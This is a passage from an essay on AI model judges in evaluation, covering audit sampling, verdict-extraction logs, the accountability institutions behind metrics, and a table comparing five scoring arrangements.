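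In their study of judge replacement, Yang and colleagues found that structured debate between judges can change verdicts substantially. But a program has to extract each verdict from the text, and it needs a fallback for when it cannot find one. Without a log of these steps, nobody can tell whether the debate or the program changed the result. Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish this log, along with estimates of how strongly the judges' errors depend on each other.

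Checking the judge, and then checking its checkers, is manageable if each level checks fewer items than the one below. Suppose a judge marks 100,000 answers, experts mark a random 500 of them, and a senior panel reviews 25 of the experts' marks, few enough for anyone to read in an afternoon. If the judge and the experts agree on 90% of the 500, the margin of error on that rate is about 2.6 points, however many answers the judge marked.

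Somebody other than the developer should draw the sample. A random sample is not enough to catch rare dangerous answers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The evaluator would have to add answers likely to be dangerous, such as responses to deliberate attacks on the system.

For code or arithmetic, the chain of checks ends when someone runs the program or does the sum. For open-ended answers, it ends with people the forum accepts as competent. They will sometimes be wrong, but they can explain a decision under questioning and can lose their position if they decide carelessly. Adding another model at the top of the chain would not help, because someone would still have to answer for that model's verdicts.

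### Did accountability ever come from the metric?

A critic could object that none of this is specific to model judges, since no one can hold a unit test accountable either. On this view, accountability always came from the institutions around a metric, and the same institutions can provide it for a model judge. The word error rate was trustworthy because NIST ran the tests, and the Army Corps's figures mattered because Congress could refuse to fund a dam.

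Fixed metrics without such institutions support the objection. Guha and colleagues recall that Google once claimed its Gemini model had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, which has an answer key. Google had prompted its model in an unusual way, and GPT-4 came out ahead under standardized conditions. The answer key did not prevent the misleading comparison, which outsiders corrected by repeating the test.

Professionals exercise judgment and can still be held accountable for it. A medical board has no formula for negligence, but it can question a doctor, hear from other experts and withdraw the doctor's license. A public body could likewise run a model judge on secret questions, publish the judge's prompt afterwards, hear complaints and answer to a legislature.

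However, a forum needs evidence it can check, which fixed rules provided. A rival laboratory could recalculate an error rate from the transcripts without special expertise. To check a model judge's holistic marks, it would need experts to read the answers, and those experts might disagree. Fixed rules also restrained the institution doing the scoring. If NIST had scored a favored contractor leniently, the other teams could have proved it, whereas a judge prompt worded slightly in a contractor's favor is much harder to detect.

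So the objection is right that a metric cannot replace an institution, but a model judge requires a stronger institution than a metric does. That institution must have experts, access to the logs and enough money to grade a sample again. But evaluators also find it harder to blame the rule when they use a model judge, because someone who picked one of 24 possible scores can hardly claim that the result was inevitable.

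### Five arrangements compared

The table rates how well five ways of scoring AI systems provide the services that institutions got from fixed rules. The "frozen open judge" is a downloadable model that the evaluator keeps unchanged and uses with a published rubric. The "closed holistic judge" is a commercial model that gives an overall mark. The "mixed panel" combines models from several developers with people who settle disagreements between the models. The ratings are rough judgments. Those in the last column assume a forum with the power to ask questions, and without one they would all be "weak".

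| Arrangement | Scores travel | Scores hold over time | Scores ignore persons | Scores can be challenged | Someone is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed metric | Strong, if the settings are public | Strong, until answers leak or scores reach the maximum | Strong, though the choice of test can favor someone | Strong for faulty keys and tests | Fairly strong, because outsiders can check the rule |
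| Frozen open judge with rubric | Fairly strong, with the same software and hardware | Strong, until systems outgrow the judge | Medium, because it may favor related models | Medium, one criterion at a time | Medium, because outsiders can rerun it |
| Closed holistic judge | Weak | Weak, because the provider can change or withdraw it | Weak to medium, even without names | Weak | Weak, unless the evaluator discloses its choices and logs |
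| Mixed panel | Weak to medium, and only with the same panel | Weak to medium, because any member can change | Medium, because members share some biases | Medium, because disagreements get a human review | Medium, if a named person settles disputes |
| Human experts | Weak to medium, because another group may differ | Weak to medium, because experts leave | Medium, if they do not know whose work it is | Medium, because they can explain their reasons | Strong, if they are named and must give reasons |
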